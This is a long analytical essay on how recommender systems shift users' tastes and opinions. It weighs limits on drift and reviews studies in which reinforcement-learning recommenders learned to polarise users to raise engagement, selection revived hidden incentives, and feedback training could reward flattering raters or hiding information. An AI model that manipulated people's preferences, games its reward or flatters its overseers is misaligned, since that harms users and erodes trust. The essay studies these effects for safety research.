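In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, people's own choices also limited the influence of recommendations. Liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side more often than chance would predict. Liu and colleagues mention a longer experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes. A recommender may therefore considerably change the viewing behavior it logs while hardly changing viewers' attitudes.

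### A bias that grew with repetition

The clearest evidence of accumulation comes from a laboratory-style task with no recommender. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but the first participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time.

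Fifty new participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their minds. Glickman and Sharot measured bias by people's first answers, so copying the classifier's response to the same faces could not explain the result. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first block of 50 trials to 61.4% in the last. The increase averaged about 0.04 percentage points per trial, far too little for anyone to notice in a single one.

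The effect depended on both the classifier's answers and where people thought those answers came from. Participants' bias did not grow when they saw answers from other people, who were less biased than the classifier. When they saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person, their bias grew about half as much as when they knew the answers came from the classifier.

In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. Participants who worked with an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high became more biased, by about one point per block. Those who worked with an accurate algorithm became steadily more accurate. A limit on cumulative influence would therefore also restrict helpful learning unless it depended on the direction of the change.

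These experiments show that small influences can add up in real people over a few hundred interactions, which none of the feed experiments establishes. But judging faces for half a second is very different from having a taste in music or a political opinion. Participants could also reasonably have believed that the classifier was better at the task than they were. Nobody retrained the classifier on the judgements it had influenced, so the loop was never closed. It is unknown whether the bias would have stopped at the classifier's own 65% or worn off by the next day, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long it lasts.

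### What a short trial leaves out

Some outcomes may take longer to change. According to a summary by the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the X experiment works, opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which might take much longer than several weeks to change. The lack of an effect on party identification after seven weeks is therefore weak evidence about what would happen over several years.

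A short trial can also exaggerate long-run effects. People may react strongly to an unfamiliar feed and then get used to it, as they do in the models with boredom or adaptation. If so, multiplying one week's effect by 52 would greatly overstate the effect over a year.

Influence between users can make the total effect larger than the measured one. In the earlier network example, a push to everyone moved each person more than five times as far as the same push to one user alone. Experiments on scattered individuals measure something close to the smaller effect. Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of fewer than one in 10,000 of the about 231 million American adults who used Facebook every month in 2020, so hardly any of the participants' friends would have had an altered feed too.

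The recommender also influences what the control group reads. Users of X's chronological feed don't see the algorithm's selection, but they read posts by people who do, and by people who write to be promoted by it. In the data of Gauthier and colleagues, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one, which gives writers a reason to imitate what the algorithm favours. If the resulting changes in what people post moved everyone's opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, and direct use of the algorithm added 0.1, the algorithm's users would drift by 0.3 and the control group by 0.2. Even a perfectly run trial would measure only the difference of 0.1.

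The supply of content can respond in the same way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, like nearly all research on YouTube, treat the set of available videos as largely fixed, although producers respond to what gets watched. Sampling more individual users would not remove this limitation, because changes in supply would affect both groups equally.

### Which evidence bears on the return rate?

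To estimate κ, researchers need to know how much of a shift remains at various times after the exposure ends, but in most of these experiments the last measurement came too early to show this.

| Study | Length of exposure | Last measurement of attitudes or judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | during exposure |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | during exposure |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | one day after |
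| Glickman and Sharot (faces) | 300 trials | during exposure |
| Liu and colleagues | about 23 minutes | immediately after |

Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people inside the feed during their experiments and again the day after, which allows a rough comparison of the effect before and after a one-day delay. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 3.24 degrees warmer than the control group in the surveys inside the feed and 2.11 degrees warmer the day after, a drop of about a third. In the experiment that added hostile posts, people were 2.56 degrees colder than the control group inside the feed and 2.48 degrees colder the day after, almost no change. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether a third of the effect faded overnight or almost none did. The surveys inside the feed also covered the whole week, so they don't show how large the effect was at the end of it.

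Evidence on taste is no better. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo did question listeners again after their four weeks of electronic music had ended, but they had no group that went without the music.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing changes. Their automated accounts watched far-right videos and then switched to mainstream ones. Far-right videos almost vanished from the recommendations beside the video after about 30 mainstream videos, whether the account had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right ones. Homepage recommendations changed more slowly, especially for accounts with the longer history, and still included a few far-right videos after 90 mainstream ones. The results show that the recommender reduces far-right recommendations fairly soon once a person's viewing changes, but they don't show how soon a person whose opinions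 have shifted would start watching something else.

On a real platform, the return rate κ that limits drift depends on both the person and the feed. The accounts that people followed while using X's algorithm would keep supplying similar posts after they turned it off. Opinions might therefore return quickly in an experiment that restored the original list of accounts, but hardly at all in one that left the new list in place. Ordinary users keep the accounts they have chosen to follow, so a ceiling of δ/κ based on the faster rate would be too low for them.

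Measuring this combined rate looks feasible. If the 2.11-degree shift faded by 10% a day, only 0.1 degrees would remain four weeks after the feed returned to normal, compared with 1.6 degrees if it faded by 1% a day. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, with 727 people, was too small to distinguish these two rates reliably, but a similar one with about 2,600 people could. The 2020 Facebook experiment had nine times that many participants.

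## Does training a recommender only on immediate results prevent drift?

An operator could limit how far into the future a recommender is trained to optimise, instead of limiting how far each recommendation may move a person. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over months can do better by making people easier to please. One trained only on the next click is not rewarded for what a person does later, so its training never favours giving up a click now in order to change that person, although its recommendations may still do so.

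### An incentive and an effect

Suppose a listener has a 60% chance of playing an acoustic song that a service offers her and a 50% chance of playing an electronic one. Each offer raises her chance of playing that style by one percentage point, up to 70% for acoustic songs and 90% for electronic ones. A service trained to maximize the chance of the next play always offers acoustic songs. A service trained to maximize total plays over at least the next 39 offers does better by offering electronic songs from the start, although it gets fewer plays at first.

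The second service has an incentive to change her taste, because it earns more once it has changed. The first has no such incentive, but it still raises her chance of playing acoustic songs by 10 points. The second raises it by 40, so next-play training helps a lot here. If the two ceilings were swapped, both services would offer only acoustic songs, her chance of playing them would rise to 90%, and next-play training would prevent none of the drift. Next-play training prevents only the changes that reduce plays at first and increase them later. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) also warns that short-sighted recommenders can shift preferences.

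Researchers call the second service's incentive an instrumental control incentive. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that a system has this incentive over a variable if, when it could choose its effect on that variable separately from its other effects, the choice would matter to its reward. The next-play service has no such incentive over the listener's future taste, even though every song affects it.

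### Learning to polarise users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that plan ahead. These recommenders are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that led to them. They call it "user tampering" when such a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase long-term engagement.

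Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on social media research, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

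The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which way the user leaned. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles until about halfway, and left-wing articles after that. Right-wing users got the reverse. Centrists, whom the articles could not polarise in this simulation, got what they already liked. The recommender also used this strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

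As a rough calculation, if each right-wing article raised a left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing article by a tenth of its current value, seven of them would raise that chance from 40% to the maximum. The expected number of clicks over the session would then be about 18, compared with 12 from left-wing articles alone. Next-click training would prevent this, because a right-wing article has only a 10% chance of a click. But the protection depends on the assumption that opposing articles polarise people. If people moved towards whatever they read, a next-click recommender would polarise left-wing users by showing them left-wing articles.

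The recommender could have earned similar rewards without polarising anyone, by picking sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with the most successful one. But it learned the polarising strategy every time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training.

### How selection can bring the incentive back

An operator who trains only on immediate results may still reward long-term influence by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm causes. They call an incentive for such a shift hidden if the learner would not act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited training. Other parts of the training process can reveal the incentive, so that the learner does act on it.

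In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains one point in the next round. Cooperating would be like a recommender offering a less popular item that makes the user easier to please tomorrow.

| | Previous choice: defect | Previous choice: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −½ | ½ |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

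Defecting always scores better in the current round, so an agent trained only on that round should defect, and with ordinary training agents almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on its current-round score, but many cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacements.

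Based on the table, a learner that always cooperates scores 0 per round and one that always defects scores −½, so an outer loop that looks only at the latest scores will copy the cooperator. Because each learner's score reflects its own earlier choices, selection has the same effect as training on longer-term results, even though neither the learners nor the outer loop plans ahead.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one inherits the consequences of another's choices. If a cooperator and a defector swap places every round, the defector always scores ½ and the cooperator −1, so selection favours the defector. In the tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every round, where learners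 still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The incentive can also reappear without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues set a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, to ignore future rounds. In 10 of 30 runs it still cooperated most of the time. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting, so its average reward for cooperating includes points that came from earlier cooperation. The effect appeared only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting history, and context swapping prevented it.

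They also simulated 20 news recommenders, each trained to predict which article a user would click on next. They built drift into the simulation by making users more interested in the topics they were shown, so interests changed even without selection among recommenders. The types of user who liked what they saw also came back more often. When an outer loop selected the most accurate recommenders and copied them every ten steps, interests changed faster and further, and so did the audience's makeup change faster. Audiences typically ended up with a single type of user. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection increased drift in those that were right more than 60% of the time and reduced it in those that were less accurate.

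In this simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users drifted when selection was switched on. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the user population diverge, so the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another.

### When does this selection occur?

An operator selects between versions of a model when it tries out several and keeps the one that scores best after its users have had time to change. Repeatedly retraining a single model on the latest data does not involve this kind of selection.

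Suppose version A of a recommender gets 60 clicks per 100 recommendations. Version B gets 58 in its first week, but it makes its users slightly easier to please, which adds one click per 100 every week. A wins a one-week test. After five weeks the two are level in total clicks, and B wins any longer test, although both were trained only on the next click. If the operator reassigned all users to versions at random each week, A would benefit from the changes in users as much as B and would get two more clicks per 100 than B each week.

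This selection happens only if each version keeps its own users, the changes in those users last until the operator measures the score, and the winner's behaviour carries over to its successors. Testing each version briefly on new users avoids it. In performative prediction terms, scoring a version on the data its own deployment produced means choosing by performative risk, which can reward steering users in ways that ordinary retraining does not.

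This complicates the long experiments that researchers need to detect slow drift. If an operator also uses those experiments to choose the version with the most clicks, it will tend to choose the one that has changed its users in ways that most increase clicks. The operator could avoid this problem by measuring attitudes in a long test but choosing between versions on other grounds. The amount of such selection on real platforms is unknown, and Krueger and colleagues describe their model of news readers as extremely crude.

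### Planning ahead without the incentive

Short-sighted training also gives up the benefits of planning. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to keep those benefits and remove only the incentive to change people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

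A path-specific objective scores each action by the reward it would bring if users' preferences developed as they would have under some default action. The operator can estimate how preferences would have developed by simulating a trusted recommender, applying an assumed rule for how preferences usually change, or assuming they stay as they are.

If a service planned using only the initial preferences of the listener in the first example, it would assume she had a 50% chance of playing each electronic song, however many she had already heard. It would therefore offer her acoustic songs no matter how far ahead it planned. Her chance of playing acoustic songs would still rise from 60% to 70%, because leaving that change out of the objective doesn't prevent it.

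The path-specific objective also doesn't stop a system from exploiting changes that have already happened. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts only by pushing a bystander into a river. Under the path-specific objective, it takes the long way round. But if it sometimes acts at random and pushes the bystander in by accident, it then takes the shortcut. Similarly, a recommender that had accidentally changed someone's taste would then serve the new taste.

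Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation 100 times with their method. All three ways of estimating the default course slowed the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed people the same topics more often. Context swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later, as the recommenders became more accurate.

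The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues define as meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already encounter influences from many directions, but they concede that stability is hard to prove. Self-reinforcing tastes, like those in several of the user models above, would not be stable in this sense. The objective is also hard to calculate. When effects extend over more than one step, the operator can't learn from experiments alone how preferences would have developed under the default, and has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

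### Who judges the immediate result?

People click on a video before they watch it but rate it afterwards, when it may already have changed their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) provides a formal model in which this difference matters. Standard models of decision-making give a person one fixed reward function, but this model has a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the system influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

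In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he came to believe in them. Showing them to him is worth −100 by his current preferences and +100 by the preferences he would have as a believer. If Bob judges each round by his preferences at its start, converting him scores a total of −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system trained only on immediate results therefore doesn't convert him. But if he judges each round by his preferences at its end, converting him scores +100 in the first round, so the same training doesn't prevent it.

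Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this second case, because people compare replies after reading them. Such training could reward a model for winning raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They see sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as consistent with this account. That is an interpretation of known behaviour and doesn't show that the models have changed anyone's lasting preferences.

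Training a recommender on longer-term results can also reduce its influence. Clickbait attracts clicks but erodes users' trust over time, so a recommender trained only on the next click will offer it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon can also reward other kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive use. In one example Carroll and colleagues constructed, influencing the person is the best strategy only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds.

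Since no horizon removes every kind of influence, they compared eight objectives that differ mainly in whose preferences count.

| Whose preferences judge the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | can reward changing the person |
| The person's at the end | ignores any earlier objections |
| The person's at the start | can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
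| Those the person would have had without the system | can still reward influence |
| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | may permit little beyond doing nothing |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | permits clickbait |
| Those of one chosen version of the person | somebody has to choose the version |
| Those of every version the person could become | often permits only doing nothing |

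Of these, only forbidding influence directly restricts the effect on people. It requires preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system, which amounts to a drift limit of zero. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, only a system that did nothing met this requirement.

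## Which limits would bound the total drift?

A ban on all influence would leave a recommender with almost nothing to do, so a workable limit on total drift has to allow some influence. Operators could keep an account of their influence on each person, penalise drift during training, or add training data that the recommender has not affected. People could also protect themselves by consuming less. Of these measures, only the account sets a firm limit on drift, and only if the operator knows how much each recommendation shifts people and how fast they recover.

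### An allowance for each person

Unlike a step cap, a ledger would give each person a total allowance, D. Recommendations would use up the allowance, and recovery would restore it. The version below is an illustration, not a published proposal.

Suppose D is 0.05 on a scale of taste from 0 to 1, a full-strength recommendation moves a listener's taste by 0.001, and a tenth of any shift fades overnight. The ledger therefore cancels a tenth of the spent amount each night. Without a limit, the service would make 20 full-strength recommendations a day, all towards electronic music.

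| Day | Spent at the start | Full-strength recommendations allowed | Spent at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 20 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 15 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 5 | 0.049 |
| Later days | about 0.045 | 5 | about 0.050 |

The ledger keeps the listener within 0.05 of her anchor, whereas without it she would eventually be 0.2 away. When the allowance runs out, the service can recommend only songs that leave her taste where it is or move it back. After that, it can move her taste away from the anchor only by as much as she recovers, which is 0.005 a day (a tenth of 0.05), or five full-strength recommendations.

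A step cap would have to be 0.00025 to give the same guarantee for 20 interactions a day. That cap would forbid a documentary that moves a viewer by 0.03 in one evening. The ledger would allow it, and even if the viewer's allowance were used up, would allow another after nine nights.

The guarantee fails if the operator overestimates the return rate. Suppose the listener really loses only 1% of her displacement a day, while the ledger still credits 10%. The service keeps making five full-strength recommendations a day and the ledger never shows more than 0.05. Her real displacement is 0.16 after 30 days and 0.49 after a year, on its way to 0.5. In general, the highest displacement the ledger allows is

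D × (assumed return rate)/(true return rate).

If she doesn't recover at all, she crosses the whole scale in a little over six months. The feed experiments could not distinguish a return rate of 10% a day from one of 1%, so a tenfold error is quite possible. People also recover at different rates, and an operator who wanted to protect everyone would have to use the slowest rate.

Giving no credit for recovery would avoid this risk. The ceiling of 0.05 would then hold for any return rate, but the listener would use up a lifetime's allowance on her third day. Apple's early privacy software, by contrast, renewed the whole allowance daily. A recommender's operator who did that would in effect assume that people recover completely overnight.

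The operator also has to know how far each recommendation moves the listener, and experiments are too imprecise to measure steps of 0.001. Counting every recommendation as a full step of 0.001 would be safe, but the ledger would then limit how much people use the service. It would also ignore direction, so twenty steps a day in random directions would use up the allowance as fast as twenty aligned ones, although they would typically leave the listener only about 0.01 from her anchor.

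The closest published proposal comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, who treat AI alignment as the control of changing preferences. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline policy. They require

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B,

where B is an "influence budget". They describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change. But Δ(t) is the whole distance from the baseline, not the change since the previous step, so their condition actually limits total drift directly. If δ_max is 0.05, expected preferences can never be more than 0.05 from the baseline.

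The budget B, by contrast, counts a displacement in every period that it lasts. A shift of 0.05 that fades by 10% a day uses 0.5 of the budget in total. A permanent shift of the same size uses 0.05 every day, so it exhausts a budget of 0.5 in ten days. Lasting influence therefore uses more of the budget than temporary influence, and the operator doesn't have to state a return rate in advance.

However, Δ(t) compares averages. If a system moved a person's preference up or down by 0.3 with equal probability, the expected preference would stay the same and the shift would not count against the budget. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would include such shifts.

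Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline open. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for an educational system. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention would protect preferences that come from addiction or discrimination, though a person might be better off losing those preferences.

### A penalty for moving people

Both kinds of account require an estimate of how far a person has moved. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning to make this estimate from ordinary records of what people saw and chose.

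As in matrix factorization, the value of an item x to a user with preferences u is u·x. They assume that the probability of choosing an item grows exponentially with its value, but they don't assume a rule for how preferences change. Instead, they train a neural network to infer a user's next preferences from past choices, checking its inferences against what the user chose next. By feeding the network its own simulated choices, they can then estimate how users would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

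Since they could not say which changes in preferences are good, they defined "safe shifts", which they trust to be fairly harmless. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. A penalised recommender chooses items to maximise the sum of their value under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, the initial ones, and those the user would have had with random recommendations.

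The researchers tested the idea on simulated users who tend to adopt preferences they expect the service to satisfy. They also made users more predictable in certain regions of taste, which gives a recommender that plans ahead an incentive to move them there. The table shows the average value of the chosen items over a session for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
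|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Next step only, penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty achieved the highest engagement, but with items that its users would originally have considered worthless. With the penalty, its engagement was 30% lower, and it served items that suited the users' original preferences well. The rise in the sum is unsurprising because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it.

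The last row also shows that users' preferences changed under the penalty, although the recommender kept serving their earlier tastes. The chosen items had a value of 5.3 under current preferences and 6.2 under initial preferences. If preferences had not changed, the two values would have been equal. The penalty depends only on the value of the chosen items, not on the distance between current and initial preferences. If a listener heard only songs she had always liked but lost interest in everything else, there would be no penalty.

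In practice, an operator could not observe preferences and would have to rely on the learned model. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared the model's estimates with the truth. The estimates put the recommenders that plan ahead in the correct order, and a penalised one trained entirely on simulated choices did almost as well as before, with a true sum of 15.5. But the estimates made unpenalised recommenders look better than they were, with a sum of 7.2 for one whose true sum was 3.4. Such estimates could help an operator choose the less harmful of two recommenders, but they would be a poor basis for certifying that drift is below a fixed limit.

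A recommender that is penalized for people's drift will still cause it if the drift raises engagement enough. Suppose a displacement d raises engagement by gd and incurs a penalty of 10d². The best displacement for the recommender is then g/20, which is 0.05 if g is 1. If a new format quadruples the engagement gained from drift, the best displacement rises to 0.2 under the same penalty.

The two safe shifts can also conflict. In the simulation, random recommendations moved users' preferences away from where they began, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders. The random baseline also depends on the catalogue, which the operator may control. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that any list of safe shifts is likely to be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage harmless changes. They chose a simulation that gives recommenders an incentive to manipulate users, and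 they caution that the results might not carry over to real people.

### Data that the recommender has not affected

An operator could avoid modelling users by adding data from a source that the recommender does not influence. In the framework of Lee and Zrnic, a share α of the data comes from such a source, P, and the rest responds to the model as usual:

(1 − α)D(θ) + αP.

A change in the model now moves only the share 1 − α of the data, so the contraction factor falls from εβ/μ to

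(1 − α)εβ/μ.

Here μ is the strong-convexity constant, which earlier sections called γ. If εβ/μ is 1.5, the basic theory does not guarantee that retraining settles. If a share α of the data comes from the unaffected source, the factor becomes (1 − α) × 1.5, which is below 1 only when α exceeds one third. If εβ/μ is 3, α must exceed two thirds.

These data anchor the model, but they anchor people only to the extent that people respond to the model. In a variant of the earlier example, people who respond to the model are at y = 1 + 1.5θ, the unaffected source is always at 1, and the operator uses squared loss, so the best fit is the average over both kinds of data.

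| Unaffected share α | Contraction factor | Model settles at | People settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | never | no limit |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| nearly 1 | nearly 0 | 1 | 2.5 |

When the model doesn't affect half the data (α = 0.5), retraining settles, but people end up at 7, although they would be at 1 if the model predicted 0. Even if nearly all the data are unaffected, people still move to 2.5, because they respond to the model's predictions even when retraining hardly changes them. The unaffected data also make the model less accurate, so at α = 0.5 it predicts 4 for people who are at 7.

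When people remember earlier models, a larger share of the data must come from outside. In the earlier example, where ε was 0.6, retraining would settle without any outside data if people forgot each model immediately. With memory, the operator needs more than a third of the data to come from outside, and no share is enough if people never forget.

The outside source also has to stay still. Lee and Zrnic bound how far the stable model moves when the source changes. With α = 0.5 in the example, the model can move twice as far as the source, and the people who respond to it move three times as far. A source that drifted by 0.001 a round would move people by 0.003 a round.

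One simulation used the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, some of whom adjusted their data to look more creditworthy. When the unaffected group stayed the same, a larger unaffected share helped retraining keep up with the stable model. When that group changed at random in every round, a larger share made the results worse. The researchers measured the model's performance relative to the stable one, not how far the customers moved.

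Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, prove a similar result for models that train partly on their own output. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. Suppose the share of some label in the model's predictions differs from its share in the training data by at most c. The share in the predictions then never differs from the original human share by more than

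c(m + k)/m.

This is the ceiling δ/κ in another form, with c in place of the push δ and the human share of new data, m/(m + k), in place of the return rate κ. The limit is 5c if the model labels 80% of the new data and 2c if it labels half. Any human share above zero gives a finite limit here, whereas the example above required a third. That example needed a larger share because people there overreact to the model's predictions, while the model's labels only repeat them.

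In a test with images, half of which showed dogs, Taori and Hashimoto retrained a classifier 90 times. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. In another test, about 70% of the people in photographs of activities were women. The first model already labelled 90% as women, so c was about 20 points and the limit was above 100%, which ruled nothing out. After 16 rounds, the models labelled 97% and 95% as women.

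The theorem assumes that people keep producing the same kinds of examples and labelling them in the same way, which may not hold with a recommender. Even when Ana finds a song for herself, her choice isn't unaffected data, because years of recommendations have influenced her taste. Data from people who have never used the service would be a better anchor, though these people may differ from its users, and other services may have influenced them.

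Drift also depends on how a model turns its estimates into output. Taori and Hashimoto had language models complete sentences and then retrained them on the results. When the models searched for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When they sampled from the likely continuations instead, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

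If Ana plays 52% of the electronic songs and 48% of the acoustic ones, a recommender could similarly offer her the two styles in those proportions instead of always choosing electronic music. If listening draws her taste towards the mix she hears, a mix that matches her taste won't shift it overall. This removes the systematic drift, but nothing corrects small chance movements, which can still add up.

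### People who consume less

People might also limit their own drift by clicking less, as users do in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model. Under the most practical rule in their paper, a user divides time into blocks, clicks on recommendations at the start of each block and ignores them for the rest. If the user's opinion at the end of a block is too far from the original one, the user clicks fewer times in the next block.

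In one of their simulations, opinions run from −1 to 1, the user starts at −1 and the service always recommends 1. The user tolerates a drift of 0.1 and checks every eight steps. Under the rule, the user clicks twice in each block of eight steps, then goes six steps without clicking, and ends the block within about 0.01 of the original opinion. But after the second click the displacement is 1.3, or about two thirds of the scale, so the rule limits drift only at the checks.

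The rule also reduces how much content the user enjoys. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh score each rule by the benefit from clicking minus the drift at the end. If the two are weighted equally and every click is worth 1, always clicking scores −0.19 in this example, giving up the service scores 0, and the adaptive rule scores 0.12. Users who care much more about content than about drift would do better by always clicking.

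The results depend on opinions recovering very quickly. In the model, a person's original opinion has at least as much weight as their present one, so anyone who stops clicking loses at least half of any displacement in a single step. If people lost only 1% per step, the six steps without clicks would undo just 6% of the displacement.

People who stop clicking can also drift because of their friends. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) adds a social network to the model. The user now clicks with some probability and lowers it whenever the drift reaches the tolerance. The paper proves that this probability eventually falls to zero if constant clicking would take the user beyond the tolerance and the user has no influence on others.

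The user's opinion still doesn't return to its starting point if everyone else keeps clicking. Suppose everyone starts at −1 and the service always recommends 1. One of the paper's simulations gives a weight of 0.4 to a person's original opinion, 0.1 to the average opinion of others and 0.5 to a recommendation that the person clicks. With these weights, the people who keep clicking end up at about 0.11, and the one who never clicks ends up at about −0.78. That person's opinion moves a fifth as far as the others' opinions do, entirely because of their influence.

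The rule works better when more people use it. When Mollabagher and Naghizadeh simulated 10,000 people who all followed it, the distribution of opinions ended up close to what social influence alone would have produced.

A person has to notice drift before reacting to it. The users in these models remember their original opinion exactly. Suppose instead that someone compares today's opinion with the one from 30 days ago and reacts only if they differ by at least 0.2. A drift of 0.005 a day produces a difference of only 0.15, so this person would cross the whole scale in 200 days without ever reacting. People are therefore least able to resist slow drift by themselves, and a step cap permits slow drift.

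Still, users who do notice the drift have an advantage over any single operator, because they react to their total displacement and don't need to know which service caused it.

### How the remedies compare

The table also includes three approaches from earlier sections: a fixed range of models, next-click training and no-regret retraining. It leaves out delayed retraining, which does not prevent a runaway, and remedies such as a growing catalogue, which depend on one model of users.

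| Remedy | Bounds each step or the total? | With memory? | With several learners? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | each step | total stays bounded only if people recover | pushes from all services add up | allows steady drift in one direction |
| Ledger with credit for recovery | total | yes, if the credit is no faster than real recovery | only with one shared ledger | needs the return rate and the size of each push |
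| Ledger without credit | total | yes | only with one shared ledger | the allowance soon runs out |
| Fixed range of models | total | yes, if people recover | yes, but the services' limits add up | somebody has to measure the response and set the range |
| Penalty on estimated drift | neither, but can reduce the total | if the user model captures it | if the user model includes the other services | errors in the user model, and drift that pays for itself |
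| Unaffected training data | neither, but can stop a runaway | needs a larger share | only if enough learners use it | people can respond strongly to a stable model |
| Users who consume less | total, when users check | only if people recover | yes, except for influence through friends | slow drift is hard to notice |
| Next-click training | neither | no | no | leaves unintended drift |
| No-regret retraining | neither | model stays stable | models stay stable | a stable model can accompany any amount of drift |

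## Can anyone check that a deployed recommender keeps within such limits?

A regulator can enforce a limit only if somebody can measure whether a service exceeds it. The step cap is the hardest to check, because people differ from each other far more than one recommendation could change them.

### How many people does it take to see one step?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a single recommendation moves opinions by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. She shows it to one group and a neutral item to another, then asks both groups for their opinions. If opinions have a standard deviation σ of 0.2 and each group has n people, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

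By convention, an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The true difference Δ then has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/Δ)², or about 16(σ/Δ)².

Here σ/Δ is 200, so the auditor needs about 640,000 people in each group to test just one recommendation. The two groups together would be 55 times the size of the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. If the auditor also asks everyone for their opinion beforehand, and people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, about 120,000 per group are enough.

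A large platform has that many users, but it records their clicks, not their opinions. Even clicks can be too scarce to measure small effects. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a website where customers search for professionals to contact. Power calculations showed that the company could not accurately measure the effect of a one-place difference in ranking on the second and third pages of results in a reasonable time.

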